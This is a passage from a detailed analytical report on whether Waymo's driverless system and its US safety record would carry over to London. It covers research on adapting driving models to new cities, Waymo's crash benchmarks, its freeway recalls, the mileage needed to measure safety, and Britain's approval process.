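The imported model failed 58% of the time, compared with 45% for a local one, so only 13 percentage points of the failures are clearly due to the move. The rest came from the weakness of both models, which had learned from 3,200 nine-second scenarios, or eight hours of traffic. If Wang and colleagues had reported only the imported model's 42% success rate, a reader could easily have attributed all of its failures to the move to Singapore.

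Practice in simulation on Singapore's map helped the model much more than those eight hours of recordings. It ran for a billion simulated steps, which at ten steps a second is nearly 28,000 hours of driving. The same kind of practice on Boston's map also improved the model's driving in Singapore, but by much less. This is evidence that the local map mattered, and not just the extra training.

Adding Singapore recordings to the practice gave only a modest further improvement. This would suggest that Waymo could do much of its London training in a simulation with accurate streets before the software drives there. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete maps can leave out kerbside parking, so the model gets too little practice with it. This is a problem in London, where a map of a residential street in Hackney might show two clear lanes even though parked cars leave room for only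 one car on most evenings.

### Keeping to the wrong side

Wang and colleagues also moved a model from Singapore to Boston. It failed in 63% of trips, and 11% of trips involved a collision, compared with 4% when a model moved from Boston to Singapore. In one example, a car kept left as it had learned to do in Singapore, entered the lane for oncoming traffic and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. After practice on Boston's map, the overall failure rate fell to 14%, and the cars in that example kept right.

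This is the risk described earlier for models trained on American roads, with left and right reversed. The experiment shows that the habit can occur in practice, but not that Waymo's software had it when it arrived in London.

A different way of training seems to avoid this problem. The TerraZero models learn without copying recordings of human driving, and one of them practised only on maps of US cities. Wu and colleagues scored how closely its driving in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, resembled real traffic there. It scored 0.747, and a model whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748, so driving on the left made no measurable difference to the US-trained model.

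Wu and colleagues think it worked because they varied the simulated cars' handling and rewarded the model for progress along whatever road the car was on. A model rewarded for following its lane learns to do so on either side of the road, while one rewarded for resembling human drivers may learn to keep right because the humans in its data always do. Waymo uses both recordings and reinforcement learning, so neither experiment shows which of these its system learned.

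In the TerraZero results, every model scored poorly for realism in Boston and Pittsburgh. The researchers traced much of this to errors in the converted maps, and the scoring in those two cities often classed real human drivers as being off the road. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models couldn't cope with old American cities.

### Twenty local scenes in Japan

In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a company entering a new area should use whichever existing version of its software suits the area best or train the software further on local examples. Their planner, the part of a driving system that chooses a path, had four specialised versions for sites such as a university campus and a suburb. They tested it at three unfamiliar sites in Aichi, in central Japan.

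Choosing among the existing versions reduced the error by only 0.9 metres, even with perfect hindsight about which would do best in each scene. Further training helped much more. After the researchers trained the planner on 20 scenes from one of the new sites, mixed with 200 old ones, its average error across all three new sites was 6.9 metres, compared with 12.4 metres for the unchanged version from the nearest old site. Two of the three new sites contributed no training scenes, so some of what the planner learned at one carried over to the others. The old scenes mainly kept the planner from getting worse at the original sites.

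The researchers also tried creating variety artificially by rotating lanes on the old maps by up to 45 degrees, bending their centre lines and removing some of their edges. At an open park, where the planner did worst, this reduced the error from 31.9 metres to 11.1 without using any local scenes. The method takes little effort, and Waymo could use something similar to prepare for streets that meet at odd angles.

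However, these errors are not a good measure of driving. The researchers recorded the furthest that a planned path moved sideways from the line of its starting lane during eight seconds, so a car that correctly turns a corner gets a large error and a car that barely moves gets almost none. Li and colleagues found that two other adaptation methods achieved low errors partly by planning paths that were nearly stationary or took little account of the scene.

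They also tested their approach on nuPlan, training on three cities and holding out another. Adaptation reduced the sideways error in the unseen city, but the planner drove worse than before when it controlled a simulated car. Judged by the first test alone, the adaptation would have looked successful.

### What carries over to Waymo

The research models have had far less training than Waymo's. The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 clips of 20 seconds each, and the Boston part of its training set is little more than two hours long. Waymo's scaling study used about 200,000 times as much driving as that Boston part. The models may differ less in size, at least in the part that plans a path. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents an open research model with 68 million parameters, while the largest model in Waymo's study had 118 million. But the KE:SAI model took under a day to train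 on eight graphics processors, and Waymo's foundation model is too large to run in a car.

More data from more places should shrink the initial gap, as Wayve's results with mixed British and American data suggest, but it may not close the gap completely. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading prediction models performed poorly in new cities despite being trained on large datasets.

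The experiments also simplify what the car senses. SparseDrive and the KE:SAI model use only cameras, so an unfamiliar-looking street can affect everything they do, including their estimates of distance. Waymo also has lidar and a detailed map, so these experiments probably exaggerate the gap it would face. The simulators used by Wang and Wu probably understate the gap. They give the model the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so it can never misread a British traffic light or miss a cyclist.

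A more basic weakness of path error is that it treats the human driver's choice as the only correct one. A model that follows the human's exact line but drives 2 mph slower is 2.7 metres behind after three seconds, and its average error is 1.3 metres, about the same as SparseDrive's in Holland Village. A model that matches the human's speed but drifts a metre sideways over the same three seconds and clips a cyclist has an average error of only 0.5 metres. On a narrow street, a model that sensibly pulls in for an oncoming car would also score badly if the human in the recording went first.

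Tests in which the model controls the car avoid this problem and often give different results. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, found that scores against recordings reflect driving ability "only weakly". Wang's success rates and Wu's realism scores are therefore more useful, although the other vehicles in those tests are still simulated.

None of the experiments covers enough driving to reveal rare faults. Wang and colleagues tested their models in 800 nine-second scenarios per city, or two hours of traffic. Even with 20 cars moving at 12.5 mph in each scenario, that would be only about 500 miles of driving. A fault that occurs once every 133,000 miles, which may have been the rate of the school bus violations in Austin, would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in that distance.

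## Does Waymo's US safety record tell us how safe it would be in London?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes in five US cities than human drivers do. This is the best available evidence of how safe the system is with nobody at the wheel, because it has not yet driven that way in London. But the US record can predict safety in London only if the system drives about as well there as in the US, which is still an open question.

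### The record to June 2026

Waymo's newest data cover 271.3 million rider-only miles to the end of June 2026. They show 95% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, which is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo's April announcement put this reduction at 92%, based on 170 million US miles, and Quartz (2026) reported 94% over 220 million miles to the end of March. In the newest data, crashes causing any injury and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were both 82% lower than the benchmark. These figures count every crash, whoever was at fault.

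| City | Rider-only miles | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles: humans | Reduction | Serious-injury crashes: Waymo / expected of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1 / 10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 2 / 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0 / 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0 / 4 |
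| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 0 / 2 |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 3 / 58 |

*The last column is calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages. It includes deaths.*

Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. That is much too large to be due to chance, but with so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The rise from 92% to 95% since April is therefore not evidence that the cars have improved.

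The evidence from individual cities is weaker. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A system only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate. Its highest rate is 1.7 times its lowest, while the highest human benchmark is 3.4 times the lowest. San Francisco shows a larger percentage reduction than Phoenix mainly because human drivers crash much more often there, not because Waymo crashes less. Waymo's rate per mile is therefore probably a better starting point for a new city than its percentage reduction. If Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in London and human drivers had 2, the reduction would be 66%, not 82%.

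The reductions also differ by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of humans | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
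| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo publishes no information about fault, so we can't tell from the totals how often another driver hit its car from behind. If most of these crashes happened that way, Waymo's crash rate depends partly on how closely other people follow its cars and how well they anticipate its braking. This could be different in London, for example where the car stops for people waiting at side roads.

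### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The simplest way to calculate a crash rate for human drivers is to divide the crashes in police records by the miles people drive. Waymo starts with those figures for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways (motorways). It then makes three adjustments.

The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records its own car's crash and its own car's miles, so the rate per driver is the right comparison. Because the average police-reported crash in the US involves 1.8 vehicles, counting crashes would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

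Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for unreported crashes. The US government estimates that the police do not hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. This favours Waymo, but without it the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

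The adjustment for location can matter more. Waymo divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles it drives there:

benchmark = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in cell i and rᵢ is the human crash rate there. In an invented county, people do 80% of their driving in quiet suburbs, where they have 1 injury crash per million miles, and 20% in a busy centre, where they have 6. The county's average is 2. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the centre, its benchmark is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.5. A Waymo rate of 1.5 would be 25% below the county average but 67% below the adjusted benchmark. The adjustment is right in principle, since driving in the centre is more dangerous, but it needs good data on where people drive.

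Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, because its data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If robotaxis do more late-night driving than private cars, as seems likely, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

### Criticisms of the comparison

One objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. It also cites a study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, which compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The second figure shows that Waymo isn't only beating old cars, but the study doesn't separate sober drivers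 from drunk ones. That distinction matters in Britain, where the legal standard refers to careful and competent drivers. It also matters to anyone choosing between a Waymo and a London taxi, but Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with taxis.

Critics also point out that driverless cars often travel empty between trips, with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that airbags inflate whether or not the seat is occupied. The reduction in airbag crashes is almost the same as the reduction in injury crashes, which is good evidence that empty seats explain little of the drop in injuries. This check would be hard to repeat in London because British national crash data cover only crashes in which someone is hurt and do not appear to record airbags.

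The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its behaviour contributed to them. Waymo says it excludes them because police data also leave out vehicles that were not touched. That keeps the comparison fair, but it also means the comparison can't show whether driverless cars cause more of these crashes than people do, for example by stopping in odd places.

Deaths are so rare that Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference, so it includes them among the serious-injury crashes. It also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its system replacing one of the drivers. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but it depends on how accurately the simulator reconstructs what the other driver did.

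The record also combines the miles driven by every software version Waymo has used. Waymo reasonably says that separating them by version would make each comparison less certain. But a version adapted to London would be new, so Waymo would be predicting its performance from the average of older versions.

Waymo chooses the method for calculating its own safety record, so it could choose a flattering one. However, it discloses more than most companies, publishing its miles driven, list of crashes and benchmark data, and explaining changes to its methods in release notes (Waymo, 2025). Federal rules require it to report the crashes. Other researchers can use the published data to repeat the calculation with different assumptions, which they could not do with any of Waymo's statements about London.

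### Why the cars left the freeways

The crash record can also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing for the June recall, describes 13 cases in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May. Six were in Phoenix, where the cars passed signs for closed ramps. The other seven all happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when the cars drove between cones marking a closed lane.

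According to the filing, this may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. Waymo updated the software so that it recognised the zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all 3,871 affected cars had the update by 29 June.

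On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on the state's freeways. Its spokesman told KQED that these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the repeated entries into construction zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

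Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the Californian order did not apply. It kept testing on freeways with safety drivers, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company said the construction zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes it calling them "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with a similar group of incidents in May and a recall in between. The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

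On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Cars with the second fault did not stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

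None of this changes the 95% figure, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven too few miles, and a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone doesn't add to a count of crashes. A regulator with access to Waymo's excellent crash statistics still found an imminent hazard. A system can have a low crash rate and also have a fault that will eventually kill a worker if nobody fixes it.

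The freeway pause alone does little to weaken the case for London, because most of the test area is ordinary streets. It would matter more for trips to Heathrow, since the usual route from central London uses the M4 motorway and Waymo says Londoners want to use its cars to reach airports. The fault with hand signals is more relevant to the rest of the service, because a police officer can direct traffic on any London street.

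NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, issued because a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Almost 90% of the miles in the safety record come from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, where it seldom rains for much of the year, so a fault that appears only in deep water could go undetected for a long time.

### Are British roads safer to begin with?

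British drivers cause far fewer deaths per mile than American ones, so Waymo would have to meet a higher standard. The table uses official figures for 2023 from the Department for Transport and NHTSA.

| | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | 1,624 | 40,901 |
| Deaths per billion vehicle miles | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Share who were pedestrians | 25% | 18% |
| Share who were cyclists | 5% | 3% |
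| Pedestrian deaths per billion vehicle miles | 1.2 | 2.3 |

British drivers kill about half as many pedestrians per mile as American drivers do. Pedestrians and cyclists still make up a larger share of road deaths in Britain, 30% compared with 21% in the US, because deaths inside cars are so much rarer in Britain.

People outside cars make up a larger share of casualties in London. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists accounted for about 80% of those killed or seriously injured in 2023, according to Transport for London, so Waymo's results for these groups matter more than its average. The 93% reduction for pedestrians comes from seven crashes and the 86% reduction for cyclists from nine, so both are well established for the US cities.

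National death rates may exaggerate how safe London's streets are compared with those of American cities. Transport for London counted about 3,700 people killed or seriously injured in 2023, or 0.19 per million miles, given that the city's traffic covers roughly 20 billion miles a year. Waymo's US benchmark is 0.21. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because London's counts people while the benchmark counts vehicles, and the two countries classify serious injuries differently. They still suggest that the risk in London is broadly similar to that in the places where Waymo already operates.

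Waymo could build a proper benchmark for London from official traffic counts and police records of where each injury crash happened, but it has not published one so far.

### What would have to carry over

For the US record to apply in London, Waymo's system would have to detect hazards there as early as it does in US cities, predict what Londoners will do about as well, and have equally good maps and remote support. Some of its advantages should carry over easily, because human drivers in both countries drink, look at their phones and choose to speed, and an automated system avoids these faults. They probably contribute to many single-vehicle crashes, where Waymo's reduction is 97%.

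Waymo's safety results at intersections are less certain to carry over to London, where the junctions, priority rules and sight lines are different. Intersection crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it has prevented. Many of the American crashes probably involve another driver running a red light or turning across traffic. The system avoids such crashes partly by predicting what the other driver will do, so it depends on having learned how drivers behave at that kind of junction.

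A different mix of crashes would not by itself change the prediction much. Suppose that out of 100 injury crashes involving human drivers in London, 20 are between vehicles at junctions, 30 are front-to-rear, 20 involve pedestrians, 15 involve cyclists and 15 involve motorcyclists. If Waymo achieved its US reduction for each type, it would have about 23 crashes, a 77% reduction. The prediction depends much more on whether those reductions hold in London.

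Waymo could have many more serious crashes per mile in London than in the US without exceeding the city's rate. Its US rate is about 0.011 per million miles, while London's is roughly 0.19, about 17 times as high. If Waymo has been lucky and its true US rate is at the top of the plausible range, London's is still about 6 times as high. This margin is probably the best argument for applying the US record to London, because it doesn't require the system to drive equally well there.

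Waymo's safety advantage in the US is not so large that its system could go without adaptation for London. Wayve's system seems to have performed roughly forty times worse when it first reached the US. A loss that large would eliminate Waymo's advantage, though the two companies' systems and measures differ.

### How many London miles would be enough?

Waymo could avoid the problem of transfer altogether by measuring its crash rate in London. For serious crashes, that would take years.

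Suppose the cars drive n miles without a particular kind of event. If the true rate is λ per mile and the events are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn). The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

After 1 million miles without an event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

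The benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is about one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles. To show a lower rate, Waymo would need to drive three times that distance, 30 million miles, without such a crash. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, covers 3.65 million miles a year, so it would take just over eight years.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
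|---|---|---|---|
| Any-injury crash, five US cities | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 80 days |
| Serious-injury crash, five US cities | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 years |
| Event once per 10 million miles | 0.1 | 30 million | 8 years |
| Road death, Great Britain | 0.0049 | 620 million | 170 years |

A single event would lengthen the test from 30 million miles to about 47 million, or 13 years, and a good system could easily have one. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, it would have a 22% chance of driving 30 million miles without an event. If its rate were 95% lower than the human rate, as in the US, the chance would be 86%.

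A larger fleet of 1,000 cars could cover 30 million miles in 10 months. But Waymo would be unlikely to run 1,000 empty driverless cars around London just to test them, so most of the evidence about serious crashes would have to come after the service began carrying passengers.

Less serious crashes would provide evidence much sooner than fatal ones. In its first year, a fleet of 100 cars would have two or three injury crashes at Waymo's US rate, compared with about 14 at the average US benchmark rate. A year of data would be enough to detect a serious safety problem, but not to learn much about the risk of death.

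### Why supervised miles count for less

Waymo's cars have probably driven hundreds of thousands of miles in London with safety drivers. Waymo cannot add these to its rider-only miles, because safety drivers are there to prevent crashes that would otherwise be counted.

If safety drivers prevent a share c of the crashes the software would otherwise have, its crash rate without them is the observed rate divided by (1 − c). The earlier estimate for London allowed an observed rate as high as one crash in about 130,000 miles. If safety drivers prevent 90% of crashes, the rate without them could be as high as one in about 13,000 miles. Nobody outside Waymo knows c, and it probably differs by type of crash, because a safety driver has time to stop a car that is creeping towards a barrier but may not have time to stop one that fails to brake for a child.

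Safety drivers can also make the record look worse, because they have crashes of their own, as the one on the Old Kent Road did. And a supervised car doesn't have to handle every difficult situation itself. In a standoff on a narrow street, the safety driver can take over and reverse, but a driverless car might block the street until it found a way out or got remote help.

Simulating what would have happened without each takeover can give an estimated crash rate for supervised miles to compare with the US record. Suppose there are 400 takeovers and no crashes in 2 million miles, and in simulation, four of those cases each have a 50% chance of an injury crash. The estimated rate is then 4 × 0.5 = 2 injury crashes in 2 million miles, or 1 per million. That would be higher than Waymo's US average of 0.67, even though no crashes happened on the road.

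### Combining the evidence

Engineers can combine these sources by estimating the risk of each common situation separately. Local driving shows how often the situation occurs, and simulation and US experience suggest how often the software fails in it. In the earlier example, a car met an oncoming driver on a narrow street once every 20 miles, or 50,000 times in a million miles. If there is one injury crash per 500,000 meetings in simulation, narrow streets add 0.1 crashes per million miles. If the simulated drivers give way too readily and the true figure is one in 100,000, narrow streets add 0.5, almost as much as Waymo's entire injury rate in the US. Engineers therefore learn most from local tests in situations that are common in London and rare in the US.

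Waymo could also repeat its Chandler study with reconstructions of fatal crashes in London. This would test the system on the junctions and behaviour involved in deaths there, without waiting for its cars to encounter them on the road. It could not reveal crashes that only an automated car would have, because every reconstruction would start from a crash involving a human driver.

Once there are rider-only miles in London, Waymo could combine them with the US record by giving each US mile a weight w between 0 and 1:

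estimated rate = (183w + x) / (271w + m)

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes in 271 million US miles. An estimate of their London crash rate per million miles that uses both countries' data is (183w + x) / (271w + m), where x is the number of injury crashes in London, m is London's rider-only mileage in millions, and w is the weight given to each US mile. Suppose the cars have 3 injury crashes in their first million London miles. If ten US miles count as one London mile (w = 0.1), the estimate is 0.76 crashes per million miles. If a hundred US miles count as one (w = 0.01), it is 1.3, and if US miles don't count at all (w = 0), it is 3.

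Those estimates range from excellent to mediocre on the same data because they depend on w, which expresses how well the system generalises. The similar injury rates in five US cities justify a fairly high w for a sixth. London differs from those cities in ways that they don't differ from each other, so its w has to come from comparisons such as Tokyo's results and the gap between supervised driving in London and in the US, neither of which Waymo has published.

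## What must Waymo prove before it can remove the human driver in London?

Waymo must first show the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves new vehicle models in Britain, that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The VCA's approval would in principle let Waymo send empty cars around London. To carry passengers, it would also need a permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, and the consent of Transport for London (TfL).

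The road tests so far have required none of this. In *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, Connick (2026) told the London Assembly on behalf of the Department for Transport that companies may test automated cars without a special permit. The cars must be roadworthy and insured, and a qualified person must always be ready to take control. That person may be outside the car, according to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities. But a remote assistant who only responds to the car's requests for help would not be enough.

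### The "careful and competent" driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Transport Secretary must publish a statement of safety principles to make clear what is acceptable. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with them than without them.

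Robotaxis could be as safe as careful drivers without making the roads safer overall. They would make the roads safer if they replaced journeys by tired or drunk drivers, but if they mostly replaced Tube journeys, they would add traffic and probably crashes.

In June 2026 the government published draft principles in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), which proposes to set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, and no higher. This is stricter than matching the average driver. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported such a standard and 39% opposed it, some of them because they wanted a higher one.

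The two standards can be far apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have 1 injury crash per million miles, while careless or impaired drivers cover the other 10% and have 10 per million. The average is 1.9, so a system needs 47% fewer crashes than the average driver just to match the careful ones. In this example, Waymo's 82% reduction in the US would be more than enough if it carried over to London, but a 30% reduction would not be enough.

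The draft contains no target for crash rates. The government argues that early British services will be too small to show whether a company has met one, and Waymo's London crash rate would be slow to measure for the same reason. The ten draft principles instead describe behaviour, such as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and responding to the emergency services. To assess automated cars, the VCA and DVSA have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. An examiner would soon notice a car that hesitates at every roundabout, but could easily miss a fault like the one with Austin's school buses, which may have appeared only once in 133,000 miles.

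The tenth principle covers moving a system between countries. Any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's human benchmark meets neither condition, since it comes from American counties and includes drunk drivers. Waymo could offer its US record as supporting evidence, but it would also need a British comparison. The principle also applies to "data derived from human drivers", which could include simulated road users trained on American recordings.

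The government intends to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply to a pilot scheme that relies partly on older laws. The scheme uses nearly the same standard as the draft principles, although the principles do not formally govern the pilots. The examiners' framework was also designed with pilot applications in mind.

### What the VCA assesses

At this stage, Waymo needs a vehicle special order, which exempts a car from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. It also needs the car to be listed under a 2018 law as a vehicle that can safely drive itself. The VCA assesses the evidence for both, and the Transport Secretary makes the listing. Once a car is listed, its insurer is liable for accidents it causes while driving itself.

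The main evidence is a "safety case", a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk to its passengers or to other people. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), officials audit how a company develops and monitors its system, examine the safety case, and then check the company's evidence with spot tests on roads, on a track and in simulation.

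Waymo must also show that its virtual testing is suitable for the purpose. If it relied on its simulation of London, it would have to satisfy the VCA that the simulation matches the real city closely enough. Waymo has published nothing about how close the match is.

Remote staff may only advise the car. Waymo must show that it has tested this support, including what happens if the connection is slow or fails. In the January incident in Austin, the car passed a school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. An assistant advising cars in London would need to recognise British signals, and the VCA could test that before any similar mistake on the road.

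The guidance sets no minimum number of British miles and does not exclude foreign evidence. At least some of the spot tests will presumably take place on British roads, but they will be far too short to measure a crash rate. Waymo would therefore have to base its case on its US record, simulation and supervised driving in London. It would make sense for the VCA to ask for Waymo's intervention rate, which the company has not made public.

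A listing can limit a car to certain London streets or exclude conditions such as snow, so Waymo could apply first for the area where its evidence is strongest. After approval, Waymo would have to report safety incidents such as collisions, the most urgent within 24 hours, and give advance notice of certain software changes. Advance notice matters because a new release can make a car perform worse, as may have happened in the US in August 2025.

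### The permit and TfL's consent

The Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit covers the taxi service, not the driving. DVSA checks that the company is financially sound and has plans for emergencies, complaints, disabled passengers and people who feel unsafe during a ride. It also inspects the operation on site and consults the police and other emergency services. The Department for Transport says DVSA may consider experience of running passenger services "in the UK or elsewhere", so Waymo's years of carrying passengers in the US can count directly towards its application. The first permits will probably last no more than 12 to 18 months.

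DVSA cannot grant the permit unless TfL consents. TfL has six weeks to answer. If it fails to reply, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. A valid refusal ends the application, and the legislation gives the company no specific right of appeal.

National agencies assess whether the car can drive safely, so TfL does not have to. It may consider congestion, empty cars cruising between trips, or how the service fits the Mayor's transport policies. TfL cannot consent on the condition that Waymo uses fewer cars, so any negotiation has to happen before the formal request. If Waymo later wanted to add cars to its permit, it would need TfL's consent again.

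| Decision | What Waymo must show | Must the evidence come from Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Special order and listing (VCA) | The system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human | No minimum mileage; some spot tests will probably be on British roads |
| APS permit (DVSA) | The company can run a safe and accessible passenger service | Plans and inspections must cover the British operation; experience abroad can count |
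| Consent (TfL) | The service suits London, by criteria TfL largely chooses | No driving data required, though TfL may ask about local effects |

Waymo could run empty driverless cars with only the first of these decisions. TfL's consent becomes necessary when the service carries passengers.

### The licence that Wayve and Uber used

Wayve and Uber avoided this process by keeping a human in charge. TfL licensed their cars as private hire vehicles, the British category for pre-booked minicabs. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

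In April TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, told the London Assembly that no automated vehicle could meet the private hire requirements, according to TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*. TfL's approval of Wayve's cars in August is consistent with this if Lord meant cars without a driver. In approving them, TfL did not judge that Wayve's software could drive alone. Caroline Russell, who chairs the Assembly's Transport Committee, responded in a statement published by the London Assembly that she would not expect TfL to consent to fully autonomous operation "at this stage".

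The private hire route would let a company learn where Londoners want to be picked up and how they behave in the car. But its safety drivers would still be there to prevent crashes, so the mileage would have the same weakness as Waymo's current tests.

### Who wants what

Ministers want robotaxis on the roads soon. When the pilot scheme opened, roads minister Simon Lightwood called self-driving vehicles "a transformative opportunity for Britain" (Highways News, *Applications open for operators to join UK self-driving vehicles pilot scheme*). Ministers also want the main decisions to stay national. Connick wrote that this keeps safety standards consistent, and that the old licensing categories no longer work when cars drive themselves. For example, a car-club car that drives itself to the customer's destination is hard to tell apart from a minicab. He said the government had no plans to change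 TfL's role.

London's politicians are more cautious. In April the deputy mayor for transport, Seb Dance, called the opportunities "unproven", according to OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*. The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, has said in a statement carried by TaxiPoint that the technology must not come "at the expense of jobs and livelihoods".

The London Assembly's Transport Committee said in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) that it was "unconvinced" that safety results from US cities would necessarily carry over to London's complex roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, had questioned the companies' safety claims in his evidence. The committee also heard about hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres and poor interactions with emergency services.

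The committee wants the government to give TfL the permit power. Its report also recommends letting TfL limit fleet sizes under the rules planned for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). By early November the Mayor had asked for the power to cap numbers too. A cap would address congestion and drivers' jobs, but it would do little to show whether each car drives safely. In December the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called on the Mayor and TfL to research uses of the technology led by public transport.

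### Where the approvals stand

The most recent details come second-hand from FutureSearch's *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride*, a forecasting page that tracks official statements. On 24 September Waymo confirmed that it would use the APS route but gave no launch date. On 21 October TfL said that no vehicle had been listed and that it had received no request for consent. On 6 November DVSA would not confirm whether it had an application from Waymo.

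Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander met Waymo on 20 November to discuss its trials. Five days later, after California had barred driverless Waymos from its freeways, a transport minister said the authorities would not simply accept companies' safety assurances, given how complex London's roads are. That fits the pilot guidance, under which officials test a company's evidence themselves.

FutureSearch thinks Waymo will most probably give its first paid driverless ride in London in early 2028, and is unlikely to do so before mid-2027. It assumes that Waymo will get its listing and permit in the first nine months of 2027, then spend months on driverless tests and free or employee-only rides. Waymo might move faster, since in Miami it admitted the public only two months after removing the safety driver.

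### The target dates

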